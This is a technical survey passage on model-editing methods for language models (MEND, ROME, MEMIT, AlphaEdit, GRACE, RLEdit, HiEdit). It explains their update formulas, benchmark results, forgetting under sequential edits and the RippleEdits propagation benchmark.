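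W̃v = Wv − α δ̃ (ũ · v)

where ũ · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The edit always pushes the output in the same direction, set by δ̃. The dot product decides how far, and a negative dot product reverses the push. If v is perpendicular to ũ, the dot product is zero and the output stays the same.

For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have u = (2, 1) and δ = (−2, 2), as before, with α = 0.5. Plain fine-tuning adds −αδuᵀ to the weights, a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The input v = (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with u, and the layer's output for v changes by (3, −3). If an editor keeps δ but replaces u with ũ = (0, 4), the added matrix has the rows (0, 4) and (0, −4), and the output for v changes by (4, −4). The table compares the two updates on four invented inputs.

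| Input to the layer | v | Change with u = (2, 1) | Change with ũ = (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question | (2, 1) | (5, −5) | (4, −4) |
| Rewording | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | (4, −4) |
| Unrelated question | (1, 0) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Similar question with a different answer | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (4, −4) |

Fine-tuning affects the rewording less than the edited question and also affects the unrelated question. The learned vector affects the rewording exactly as much as the edited question and does not affect the unrelated one, which is what the outer loss rewards. An editor could find such a vector if, across many sample edits, the first number was shared by many kinds of questions while the second distinguished the subject. But the learned vector also applies the full edit to the similar question in the last row. The outer loss would not have penalised this if no such question was among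 the locality examples.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace the formula to work on simple classifiers in the 1960s and apply it to any linear layer trained by gradient descent. The layer's output equals the output from its initial weights plus a sum of all the error signals from training, each multiplied by the dot product of the new input and the corresponding training input. An input perpendicular to every training input therefore gets the same output as before training.

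Real layers have thousands of inputs, which helps keep an edit local. The dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, that cosine is within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time, so an edit would barely affect a question whose vector pointed in a random direction. If an input is twice as long in the same direction, the edit changes the layer's output twice as much.

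The vectors in a trained model are not random, though. "Who is the president of Mexico?" and "Who is the vice president of Mexico?" share nearly all their words, so their vectors are probably similar. That similarity would explain why editing the first answer also made the model name López Obrador as vice president, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test this by measuring the dot products in that case.

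The formula is exact only for one matrix with a fixed input. MEND edits six or eight matrices, and changing an earlier one alters the inputs to later ones. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, point out that ordinary fine-tuning has the same complication and still works. Changing a layer's output also doesn't always change the model's answer. Later layers may not respond to the change, or it may be too small to make the new answer more likely than the old one.

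A much cruder rank-one update can also produce the new answer. Without computing a gradient, Katz and colleagues took the last token's input to a single MLP matrix and the vector that represents the new answer's token, and added a multiple of their outer product to the matrix. In 1,000 single edits to GPT2-xl, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as well as MEND, ROME and MEMIT did, but it was worse than ROME on paraphrases and neighbouring facts. Producing the new answer is thus the easier part of the task, and the choice of vectors matters more for which other prompts the edit affects.

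### Results on large models

Mitchell and colleagues reported their scores in 2021, when few researchers had edited models with billions of weights. They compared MEND with KnowledgeEditor, fine-tuning, and fine-tuning that also penalised changes on training data. All the methods edited the same matrices.

For GPT-Neo and GPT-J, "Fast Model Editing at Scale" used a set of about 68,000 edits built from Wikipedia text. Each edit paired a passage with a ten-token continuation written by a smaller model, distilGPT-2. The model being edited would have written the same ten tokens in fewer than 1% of cases. For T5-XL and T5-XXL, the paper used questions from ZsRE with plausible alternative answers. It measured drawdown on other datasets that were closer to the models' training data, OpenWebText for the GPT models and Natural Questions for the T5 models. Each cell gives edit success followed by drawdown,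 which is in perplexity for the GPT models and in accuracy for the T5 models.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with penalty | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) | 0.55, 0.195 | 0.40, 0.026 | 0.00, 0.137 | 0.81, 0.057 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.80, 0.125 | 0.36, 0.109 | 0.01, 0.068 | 0.88, 0.031 |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | 0.58, <0.001 | 0.55, <0.001 | 0.03, <0.001 | 0.88, 0.001 |
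| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 0.87, <0.001 | 0.85, <0.001 | 0.04, <0.001 | 0.89, <0.001 |

Mitchell and colleagues found that MEND had the highest edit success on all four models, but its lead varied. It beat fine-tuning by 30 points on T5-XL but by only 2 on T5-XXL, the largest model, where drawdown did not measurably differ. On GPT-J it led by 8 points, and its clearer advantage was in side effects, since fine-tuning raised perplexity four times as much.

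KnowledgeEditor almost never succeeded on these models. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, KnowledgeEditor takes the text of the edit as input instead of the gradient, so it has to learn which weights matter. Second, it rescales and shifts the gradient using rank-one matrices however long the text is, which they think is too restrictive for continuations of ten tokens. The second reason doesn't explain the failures on T5, because KnowledgeEditor succeeded with the same kind of short question on a smaller model.

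Small differences in the experimental results call for caution. Mitchell and colleagues used a single random seed throughout. They also reported scores on the validation set and used 500 examples from that set to decide when to stop training, which may slightly inflate the learned editors' scores.

### Smaller models and a simple alternative

On small models, MEND had a strong competitor in Sinitsin and colleagues' Editable Training (labelled ENN in the comparison), which prepares the model itself for later edits. Editable Training needs too much memory for the large models, so Mitchell and colleagues compared it with MEND on three models of 82 to 139 million weights. Each table cell again gives edit success and then drawdown. Drawdown is lost accuracy in the first two rows and a rise in perplexity in the third.

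| Model and task | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with penalty | ENN | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fact-checking | 0.76, <0.001 | 0.64, <0.001 | 0.99, 0.003 | 0.95, 0.004 | >0.99, <0.001 |
| BART-base, questions | 0.96, <0.001 | 0.89, <0.001 | 0.99, <0.001 | 0.98, <0.001 | 0.98, 0.002 |
| distilGPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.29, 0.938 | 0.17, 0.059 | 0.93, 0.094 | 0.25, 0.595 | 0.86, 0.225 |

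ENN beat MEND on Wikipedia text, with higher edit success and less than half the rise in perplexity. On the other two tasks, the three learned editors performed similarly. Mitchell and colleagues therefore base their case for MEND on its consistency across model sizes and on its leaving the model unchanged until someone needs an edit.

The fact-checking and question-answering tests were also easy, since a cache did about as well as MEND on both. The cache, described in the MEND paper's appendix, stores the average of the model's final internal vectors for the edited input, together with the new answer. When a new input's vector falls within a set distance of the stored one, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise the model replies as usual. With the distance set so that drawdown was similar to MEND's, the cache's edit success was 0.96 on fact-checking and above 0.99 on question-answering.

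The cache did much worse on harder material. It scored 0.32 against MEND's 0.66 on a harder version of the question-answering task, and 0.001 against 0.86 on Wikipedia text. It was also sensitive to the chosen distance. Doubling it raised drawdown to 0.25 on fact-checking and 0.22 on questions, and halving it cut edit success to 0.70 on both. The results on longer text are therefore much stronger evidence for MEND in particular than the high scores on short questions and claims, which are weak evidence.

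### Which parts of the design matter

Mitchell and colleagues removed or simplified one part of MEND at a time and repeated two of the small-model experiments. The cells give edit success and drawdown as before.

| Version of MEND | distilGPT-2, Wikipedia text | BART-base, questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.86, 0.225 | >0.99, 0.001 |
| Separate editor for every layer | 0.86, 0.195 | >0.99, 0.001 |
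| No input normalisation | 0.02, 0.370 | 0.97, <0.001 |
| No identity initialisation | 0.27, 0.898 | 0.94, <0.001 |
| Changes only u | 0.63, 0.559 | 0.98, 0.002 |
| Changes only δ | 0.80, 0.445 | 0.99, 0.001 |
| Changes only the shorter of u and δ | 0.80, 0.593 | 0.98, 0.002 |

Input normalisation and identity initialisation were essential for Wikipedia text. Without normalisation, MEND almost never succeeded, and without identity initialisation, it succeeded about a quarter of the time. Removing either also made training about ten times slower. Sharing weights between layers did almost no harm.

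The last three rows show what each vector contributes. An editor that changes only u can alter only which inputs receive the push, and one that changes only δ can alter only the push's direction. On Wikipedia text, changing δ alone preserved more of the edit success than changing u alone, but either restriction roughly doubled the rise in perplexity. MEND therefore needs control over both vectors to limit side effects. The version that changes only the shorter vector needs the fewest resources, and Mitchell and colleagues saw it as a way to edit models with more than 100 billion weights, since the shorter side of a matrix grows more slowly than the sum of both sides.

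On BART-base, every version scored at least 0.94. That fits the cache result, because a task that a simple lookup can solve is a weak test of an editor's design.

### Many edits at once

To make several edits together, MEND computes a weight change for each edit and adds the changes up. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on BART-base with 1 to 125 simultaneous edits, and trained MEND and ENN separately for each number of edits. In Mitchell's released code, a test with five edits uses batches of six examples, five to edit the model and one to check for side effects.

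| Score | 1 edit | 5 edits | 25 edits | 75 edits | 125 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND: edit success | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ENN: edit success | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MEND: drawdown | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| ENN: drawdown | <0.001 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

For 25 edits, MEND's edit success is 96% and its accuracy loss is less than 1% in the paper's text, but 0.89 and 0.011 in its table. The figures here are from the table. Another version of the table has 0.96 and 0.008, so the text's figures are probably left over from an earlier draft.

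MEND's edit success fell by almost a third between 1 edit and 125, although ENN's fell much further. This may be because, when the edited model receives one of the corrected questions, the layer's output changes by the intended amount and each of the other edits also shifts it, in proportion to its own dot product. A few small shifts do little harm, but 124 of them can add up and cancel the intended change.

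Tan and colleagues call this the cancellation effect and tested it. They kept MEND's editor network but replaced the sum with least squares to look for one weight change that has nearly the intended effect on every edited input. With 512 simultaneous edits to BERT-base, success on the edited claims rose from 79% to 93%, and accuracy on unrelated inputs rose from 73% to 90%. On GPT-2, success on the edited questions rose from 52% to almost 100%. MEND's trouble with large batches therefore comes more from how it combines edits than from the vectors its editor produces.

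Making edits one after another causes a different problem, because the editor was trained to change the original model and each edit moves the weights further from it. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) found that MEND performed poorly on sequences of edits and that training the editor on such sequences improved its scores by 23% on average.

### Limits that MEND's authors acknowledged

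Mitchell and colleagues name two main weaknesses, easy locality examples and no test of implied facts, and both lie in the data used to train and test MEND. In the slides for their talk, they set a higher standard than this data could enforce, placing "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" inside the equivalence neighbourhood and "Who is the UK deputy PM?" outside it. The data would hardly ever include either question, because its equivalent questions come from translating the original into another language and back, and its locality examples are drawn at random. The first question also reverses the fact, going from the person to the country. Tan and colleagues report that their own editor, which has the same network as MEND, still fails on such reversals.

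A MEND edit can also fail on a reworded question. After MEND edited T5-large to name Skidmore, Owings & Merrill as the designers of the Burj Khalifa, the model correctly answered "What firm was behind the design for the Burj Khalifa?" But it still answered "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?" with "Jumeirah Group", as it had before the edit.

A year later, the same five researchers wrote more bluntly in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) that existing editors struggled to capture which inputs an edit should affect and often failed altogether after many edits.

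In the original paper, Mitchell and colleagues also suggested wider uses for MEND. It might make a model produce less toxic text after someone flags a few toxic outputs, or relabel a whole class of images from one example. Such changes would affect far more than rewordings of a single question, and the paper did not test any of them.

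## Other editing methods and how many edits a model can take

MEND learns to keep a change local by training on sample edits. Other editors rely on special training of the model itself, on statistics about a layer's inputs, or on a memory outside the weights. The differences between these methods grow after hundreds of corrections to the same model.

### ENN and KnowledgeEditor

ENN's edits stay local because Editable Training (Sinitsin et al.) includes trial edits during training, which move the model toward weights that a few gradient steps can correct with little damage. The method requires no assumption about where the model stores a fact.

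KnowledgeEditor takes the model as it is and filters the gradient. For each weight matrix, its network outputs a mask A, a shift B and a step size η, which give the weight change

ΔW = η(A ⊙ ∇L + B)

where ∇L is the fine-tuning gradient. If an entry of A is near zero, the gradient barely moves that weight, however large it is. A and B are outer products of two vectors, so the mask scales whole rows and columns and can't select weights one by one. During training, the limit on output changes teaches the network which parts of the gradient to suppress. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* cites a 2021 study in which KnowledgeEditor failed after a few edits and an improved training objective raised the number to ten.

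### ROME writes one fact into one layer

ROME treats the second matrix, W, of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value v = Wk for each key k. To make a model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball", ROME uses the matrix's input at the last token of "Michael Jordan" as the key. It averages this input over several random texts placed before the name, so that the key represents the subject more than any one sentence. Gradient descent then searches for an output vector, v_new, that would make the model answer "baseball", without changing any weights.

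The weight change itself needs no further training. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) gives it as

ΔW = (v_new − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys in a large sample of text. Like MEND's update for a single token, this is an outer product, so every key receives the same push, v_new − Wk, scaled by a factor. For another key k′ the factor is k′ᵀC⁻¹k / kᵀC⁻¹k. For k itself it is 1, so the layer returns exactly the new value.

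The matrix C helps keep the edit local. Among all the weight changes that write the new value exactly, ROME's causes the smallest average squared change in the layer's outputs for the sampled keys. It relies less on directions that ordinary keys use heavily. Suppose k = (2, 1), and across ordinary text the first number has an average square of 4 and the second an average square of 1. Then C⁻¹k = (0.5, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 2. The output for a key of (1, 0), which lies in the common direction, changes by 25% as much as the output for k, compared with 40% if ROME ignored C. The output for a key of (0, 1) changes by 50% as much instead of 20%, but such keys are rarer in the sample. ROME calculates a suitable direction from text, whereas MEND has to learn one from sample edits.

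### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT writes many facts together and spreads them over several layers. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts as columns, and let R hold the gaps between the wanted outputs and the current ones. Each layer's weight change is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by λ, the protection setting that Liu and colleagues varied. The formula minimises the total squared error on old and new associations, so it accounts for overlaps between the new keys. Unlike ROME, it doesn't guarantee that each new value will be exact. For a single fact, the change is ROME's multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. A larger λ makes q smaller and the edit weaker.

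In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds an internal vector that would produce the new answer if present after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target. After recomputing the gap, it edits layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and it continues this way until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects old keys more strictly than MEMIT, whose formula trades errors on these keys against errors on new ones. It multiplies the weight update ΔW by a projection P that removes every input direction the old keys use. If k₀ is an old key, then Pk₀ = 0 and (W + ΔWP)k₀ = Wk₀, so the layer's output for k₀ stays the same. If the old keys used every direction, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. In practice, AlphaEdit also treats directions the old keys barely use as unused, so the protection is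 approximate.

### SERAC and GRACE

SERAC and GRACE do not change the original model's weights. SERAC stores each edit as text. A trained classifier decides whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit, and if so, a second, smaller model answers in place of the original model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that SERAC's developers demonstrated it on up to 75 edits.

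GRACE works like the cache that Mitchell and colleagues compared with MEND, but it operates inside the network. It compares each vector that reaches a chosen layer with stored vectors, and when it finds a close match, it replaces that layer's output instead of the final answer.

The distance limit can make GRACE almost a plain lookup table. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, applied a sequence of ZsRE edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and had another language model judge its free-text answers. GRACE's locality score was 15.5%, the same as the unedited model's. The edited model gave the new answer to 38% of the edited questions but to only 3% of their paraphrases, the same paraphrase score as the unedited model. GRACE's edits were too local to reach the equivalence neighbourhood.

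The table compares these editors with MEND.

| Editor | What it needs first | What guards locality | Where it assumes knowledge lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENN | Control of the model's training | Penalty on side effects in that training | Nowhere in particular |
| KnowledgeEditor | Many sample edits | A learned mask on the gradient | Nowhere in particular; the editor learns which weights to change |
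| MEND | Many sample edits | Divergence penalty in the outer loss | Late MLP layers, chosen by trial |
| ROME | Sample of text and a known subject | The matrix C | One MLP layer, at the subject's last token |
| MEMIT | Sample of text and known subjects | C₀ and its setting λ | A range of MLP layers |
| AlphaEdit | Sample of text and known subjects | Projection away from directions in use | The same layers, with directions to spare |
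| SERAC | Sample edits for its two networks | Classifier that judges scope | Nowhere in particular |
| GRACE | A chosen layer | Distance limit around each stored vector | Nowhere, but related questions must have nearby vectors |

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME edits a layer chosen by *causal tracing*, which measures where a network carries information about a fact. GPT-J assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers that probability to 0.001. Internal vectors from the undisturbed run are then copied into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and the layers whose vectors restore "Seattle" carry information about the answer. On average, this method pointed to early and middle MLP layers.

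Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the layers identified by tracing were outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked.

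The 94.7% should be interpreted cautiously because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably reflects failures at that one layer, which left little for other factors to explain. However, the finding held for other editors, models, datasets and measures of success. Hase and colleagues also matched the task more closely to causal tracing by adding noise to the subject and using the editor to restore the right answer. Tracing then helped somewhat to predict edit success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

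Tracing may still correctly locate the information. An edit can override a fact later in the network without changing whatever stores it, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the editor found and changed the fact's source.

### Ten thousand edits in one model

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* tested whether a model can hold thousands of edits by inserting up to 10,000 false statements from CounterFact into GPT-J. MEMIT and MEND made their edits all at once, while ROME made them one at a time. The first three score columns show the percentage of prompts on which the model ranked the desired answer above the competing one, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of those three. Fluency falls when a model's text becomes repetitive.

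| Editor | Edited statements | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 294 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 620 |

MEND's result is almost identical to the unedited model's. MEND worked for a single edit, but its performance had fallen sharply by six edits and it had no effect well before 1,000. It scored high on neighbouring subjects only because it had barely changed the model. Fine-tuning inserted the statements but ruined the model's writing. ROME's three scores were about 50%, the same as random guessing between two answers, so the model had probably lost both the old facts and the new ones.

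MEMIT kept nearly all the statements, but its score on neighbouring subjects fell by ten points. In a separate test with up to 700 facts, mixing two kinds of relation gave about the average of the results for each kind alone, so variety among the edits did not make them less effective. On ZsRE, where the new answers are true, GPT-J gave 26.4% of 10,000 answers correctly before any editing. MEMIT raised this to 96.7%, while MEND lowered it to 19.4%.

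MEMIT's success shows that one model can hold thousands of separate corrections. The experimenters supplied each one individually and did not test whether the model could infer a common pattern from them.

### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Corrections usually arrive over time, so an editor must also work on a model it has already changed. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made CounterFact edits one after another in GPT-J and GPT2-XL. They checked whether each new edit worked, whether earlier edits still worked, and whether the model could still do ordinary tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review.

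With ROME, nearly every edit succeeded at first, but scores on neighbouring subjects fell steadily and the model slowly forgot earlier edits. No two edits shared a subject, so each forgotten edit was also a failure of locality. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the facts, the model abruptly forgot most of the edits, failed the ordinary tasks and could no longer be edited. With MEMIT, the model forgot about a third as many facts as with ROME and lasted for about 1,400 edits before a similar collapse. With MEND, the model forgot earlier edits almost at once, and its performance on ordinary tasks dropped suddenly.

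Gupta and colleagues attribute both phases to the edited layer's weights moving away from their original values. The rest of the network was trained with the original layer, and each edit makes the two slightly less compatible. The distance from the original weights grew slowly during gradual forgetting and jumped at the collapse.

With ROME, a single "disabling edit" could cause that jump. Gupta and colleagues found that such an edit disabled even a fresh model, and moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. They called this a fundamental limitation of ROME, but two of them soon presented a rebuilt version meant to resolve the collapse. Edits that broke MEMIT late in a sequence did not disable a fresh model, so MEMIT's collapse depended on the earlier edits.

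Many local edits can thus add up to a broad change in behaviour, but in these experiments the change was general damage, unrelated to what the edited facts had in common.

### Growing weights

A more specific explanation of the damage is that editing makes the weights in the edited matrices too large. The size of a matrix is usually measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all its squared weights. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and a fourth editor, PMET. The norm of the edited matrices rose with all four. Norms also rise in ordinary fine-tuning, apparently without harm, but there all the matrices grow together, whereas an editor enlarges a few and leaves the others unchanged.

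The effects spread well beyond the edited layer. After 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17 of GPT2-XL, the internal vectors at layer 40 were about half as long as before. They had also changed so much that simple classifiers trained to recognise which layer a vector came from began to get it wrong.

ROME's formula shows how the growth can arise. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* analyses the simplest case, in which C is the identity matrix. The weight change then replaces the matrix's response to k and leaves its response to every perpendicular direction alone, so that

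‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The norm rises whenever the new value vector is longer than the old one. The old vector is Wk, which tends to lengthen as W grows. If each search returns a vector that is longer by a similar proportion, the growth compounds. The norms measured in the paper fit an exponential curve.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, link this growth to how the editors succeed. A matrix with a larger norm produces larger outputs, which outweigh the contributions of other layers. This helps the model produce the new fact but overwhelms information it needs for other tasks. In their tests, after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, the norm had grown to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and had doubled with AlphaEdit.

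They also found that editors raise the probability of new facts too far. The unedited Llama-3-8B recalled facts with an average probability of 0.49, but gave edited facts 0.77 after MEMIT and 0.99 after EMMET, a version of ROME that handles batches. AlphaEdit's success on all 10,000 edits rose from 73% to 88% when the search for v_new stopped as soon as the new answer became the most probable one. Their editor, ENCORE, combines this early stopping with a penalty on the norm, and made 10,000 edits without reducing performance on six general tasks.

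ENCORE's result suggests that the growth helps cause the damage, although early stopping also contributed to the result. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that, without protection, the norm of an edited matrix rose about 200-fold over a long sequence of edits, from 106 to 20,947. Its method, REVIVE, protects the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly, and this greatly reduced the growth without penalising it directly.

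### Hypernetwork editors and changing weights

Long sequences of edits cause MEND a further problem, because its editor was trained only on the original model. Even its input normalisation uses the averages and spreads of that model's layer inputs and gradients. Each edit shifts the inputs and gradients slightly, so the next edit is a little less suitable. That edit moves the model further from the original, and the errors compound. ROME and MEMIT at least compute the layer's current output, Wk, before each edit.

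Ren and colleagues found that a reasoning model edited with MEND scored zero on mathematics after only ten sequential edits.

MALMEN, Tan and colleagues' least-squares version of MEND, also saves memory by running the hypernetwork and the language model separately during training. According to Mazzia and colleagues, this lets MALMEN edit thousands of facts at once. These improvements help with edits made together, but the editor is still trained only on the original model.

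RLEdit, by contrast, trains on sequences of edits, so it learns from models it has already altered. *UltraEdit* (2025) describes this as reinforcement learning, with each weight change as an action and the quality of the edit as the reward. After each edit, the loss covers the new answer, the answers from several earlier edits, changes on unrelated inputs and the size of the weight change. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* notes that this training can be combined with most existing hypernetwork editors.

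*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a second hypernetwork that chooses which layers to change for each fact. Training rewards it for improving on the result of changing all the candidate layers, which encourages it to leave irrelevant ones alone. HiEdit changes half of the candidate layers per edit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3-8B after 8,000 single edits from ZsRE.

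| Editor | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Earliest edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.3 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 16.2 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 9.1 |
| RLEdit | 81.4 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 70.7 |
| HiEdit | 82.1 | 80.0 | 48.4 | 75.2 |

Most of the improvement came from training on sequences of edits. After editing with MEND or MALMEN, the model could answer very little, while RLEdit kept about four-fifths of the corrections. HiEdit had slightly higher edit success than RLEdit on this model, and the gap was larger on Gemma-2-9B, where HiEdit scored 82% and RLEdit 69%.

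These results are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, RLEdit and HiEdit both raised accuracy on unrelated questions above the unedited model's, whereas perfectly local edits would have left it unchanged. Thousands of edits in one question format may have taught the model that format. Second, the methods did not do as well on CounterFact's false statements as on ZsRE. When Wang and colleagues required the new answer to be the model's top choice, HiEdit retained 32% of 8,000 edits, RLEdit 28% and AlphaEdit 12%.

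The loss also permits slow drift. In Wang and colleagues' version, it compares outputs on unrelated inputs with those of the model just before the latest edit, not those of the original model. Thousands of tiny shifts in the same direction would add little to the loss, even if together they changed an answer.

When layers were chosen at random instead of by HiEdit, 80 to 81% of edits still succeeded, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 48% to between 30 and 34%. As in Hase and colleagues' experiment, editing many different layers could produce the new answer. The choice of layers mainly affected what else the edit disturbed. HiEdit's choice was only partly specific to the fact being edited, since it selected layer 13 for over 88% of the questions examined.

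### Claimed limits on editing weights

Two works from 2026 argue that damage from editing weights is unavoidable in theory. Neither proves a general limit on how many edits a model can take.

Ren and colleagues begin with the fact that a layer's internal vectors vary far more in some directions than in others. Let σ_k measure how much the vectors of n inputs vary in direction k, and let c_k be the amount by which an edit shifts a vector in that direction. They define the relative change as

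R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

Ren and colleagues' central theorem is that the same shift produces a larger relative change where σ_k is smaller, which only restates the definition. It doesn't show that edits push vectors in the weak directions or that the network uses those directions, and they say they assume neither. They also concede that a large R_k "does not directly imply behavioral failure".

Their argument that distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits also assumes that the weak directions stay fixed and that every edit pushes the same way. But their own measurements show that these directions drift quickly. If the pushes were independent and random, the total distortion would typically grow with the square root of the number of edits, so 10,000 edits would produce 100 times the distortion of one edit, compared with 10,000 times under proportional growth.

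In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction varies about 40 million times as much as the weakest. Larger relative changes were associated with lower edit success for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but not clearly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). Distortion and failure both tend to increase as edits accumulate, so these correlations can't establish that one causes the other.

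*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, claims that Llama-2-7B can take at most about 13 edits. It assumes that a layer stores more facts than it has input dimensions, so the facts' keys must overlap. It also assumes that the overlap between any two keys is at most c/√d, where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant. The proof then treats this maximum as a minimum when calculating the damage from each edit.

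The next step has another error. The thesis assumes that the edits are independent, so their typical combined effect should grow with the square root of their number, but its formula makes the effect grow in proportion to their number. Correcting this while keeping the thesis's figures would raise the ceiling from 13 edits to about 85, and the ceiling would grow in proportion to d instead of √d. The corrected ceiling would still depend on the tolerance for damage, which Guo chose to match the point of measurable forgetting, so the reported agreement with experiments partly results from that choice.

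If the keys of all the other stored facts together span the whole input space of a weight matrix, any nonzero change to the matrix alters the output for at least one of those keys. Editing a single matrix with perfect locality therefore requires an input direction that the other keys do not use, which is what AlphaEdit looks for. This result puts no lower bound on the size of the disturbance, and a small one may disappear in later layers without changing any answer.

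## Whether an edited fact reaches its consequences

An edit can work on its own question and all its paraphrases and still leave a model inconsistent, because other answers depend on the same fact. Suppose an edit changes the UK prime minister from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer. The model's answers about the prime minister should then change too, from Conservative to Labour for the party and from 1980 to 1962 for the birth year. A further edit from Starmer to Andy Burnham should change the birth year to 1970 but not the party, since Burnham also leads Labour, as the Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) reported.

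*Propagation* is the spread of an edit to questions whose answers follow from the new fact. "In which year was the British prime minister born?" tests propagation because the answer, "1970", appears nowhere in the edit pair. The model has to get from the office to Burnham and then to his birth year. Researchers call each step a hop, so this is a two-hop question. "Who is the UK PM?" doesn't test propagation, because the answer repeats the words of the edit pair. Asking for the prime minister's party would be a poor test of the Burnham edit, since a model that still relied on Starmer would also answer "Labour".

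A little calculus shows why a weight change might not reach the birth year. After one small step of plain fine-tuning on the edit pair, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

−α ∇L_edit · ∇L_related

If the gradients for the edited fact and the related question are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the loss on the related question barely changes, even if the two facts are closely connected logically. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes GradSim, a measure of how similar these gradients are, which is used to study when edits spread to related facts.

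The order of the layers may also matter. To answer immediately, a model has to identify Burnham in one layer and retrieve his birth year in a later one. MEND edits only the last few blocks, which may leave too few layers to retrieve the year.

### RippleEdits and its six kinds of question

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that measures whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. It contains 2,000 edits that add recent facts from Wikidata and 2,000 that insert false statements, half about randomly chosen subjects and half about popular ones. Hand-written rules and templates for 54 relations generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

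One edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. The table uses this edit to illustrate four kinds of question, and gives the percentage of each kind that GPT-2 XL answered correctly after all types of edit.

| Question type | What the model should do | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Name Prince as Carminowe's sibling | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
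| Compositionality I | Give Carminowe's profession as that of a sibling of Prince | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Keep its answer about Prince's mother | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The other two kinds are subject aliasing, which uses "Prince Roger Nelson" instead of "Prince", and preservation, which checks that the model still names Prince's existing sibling Tyka Nelson.

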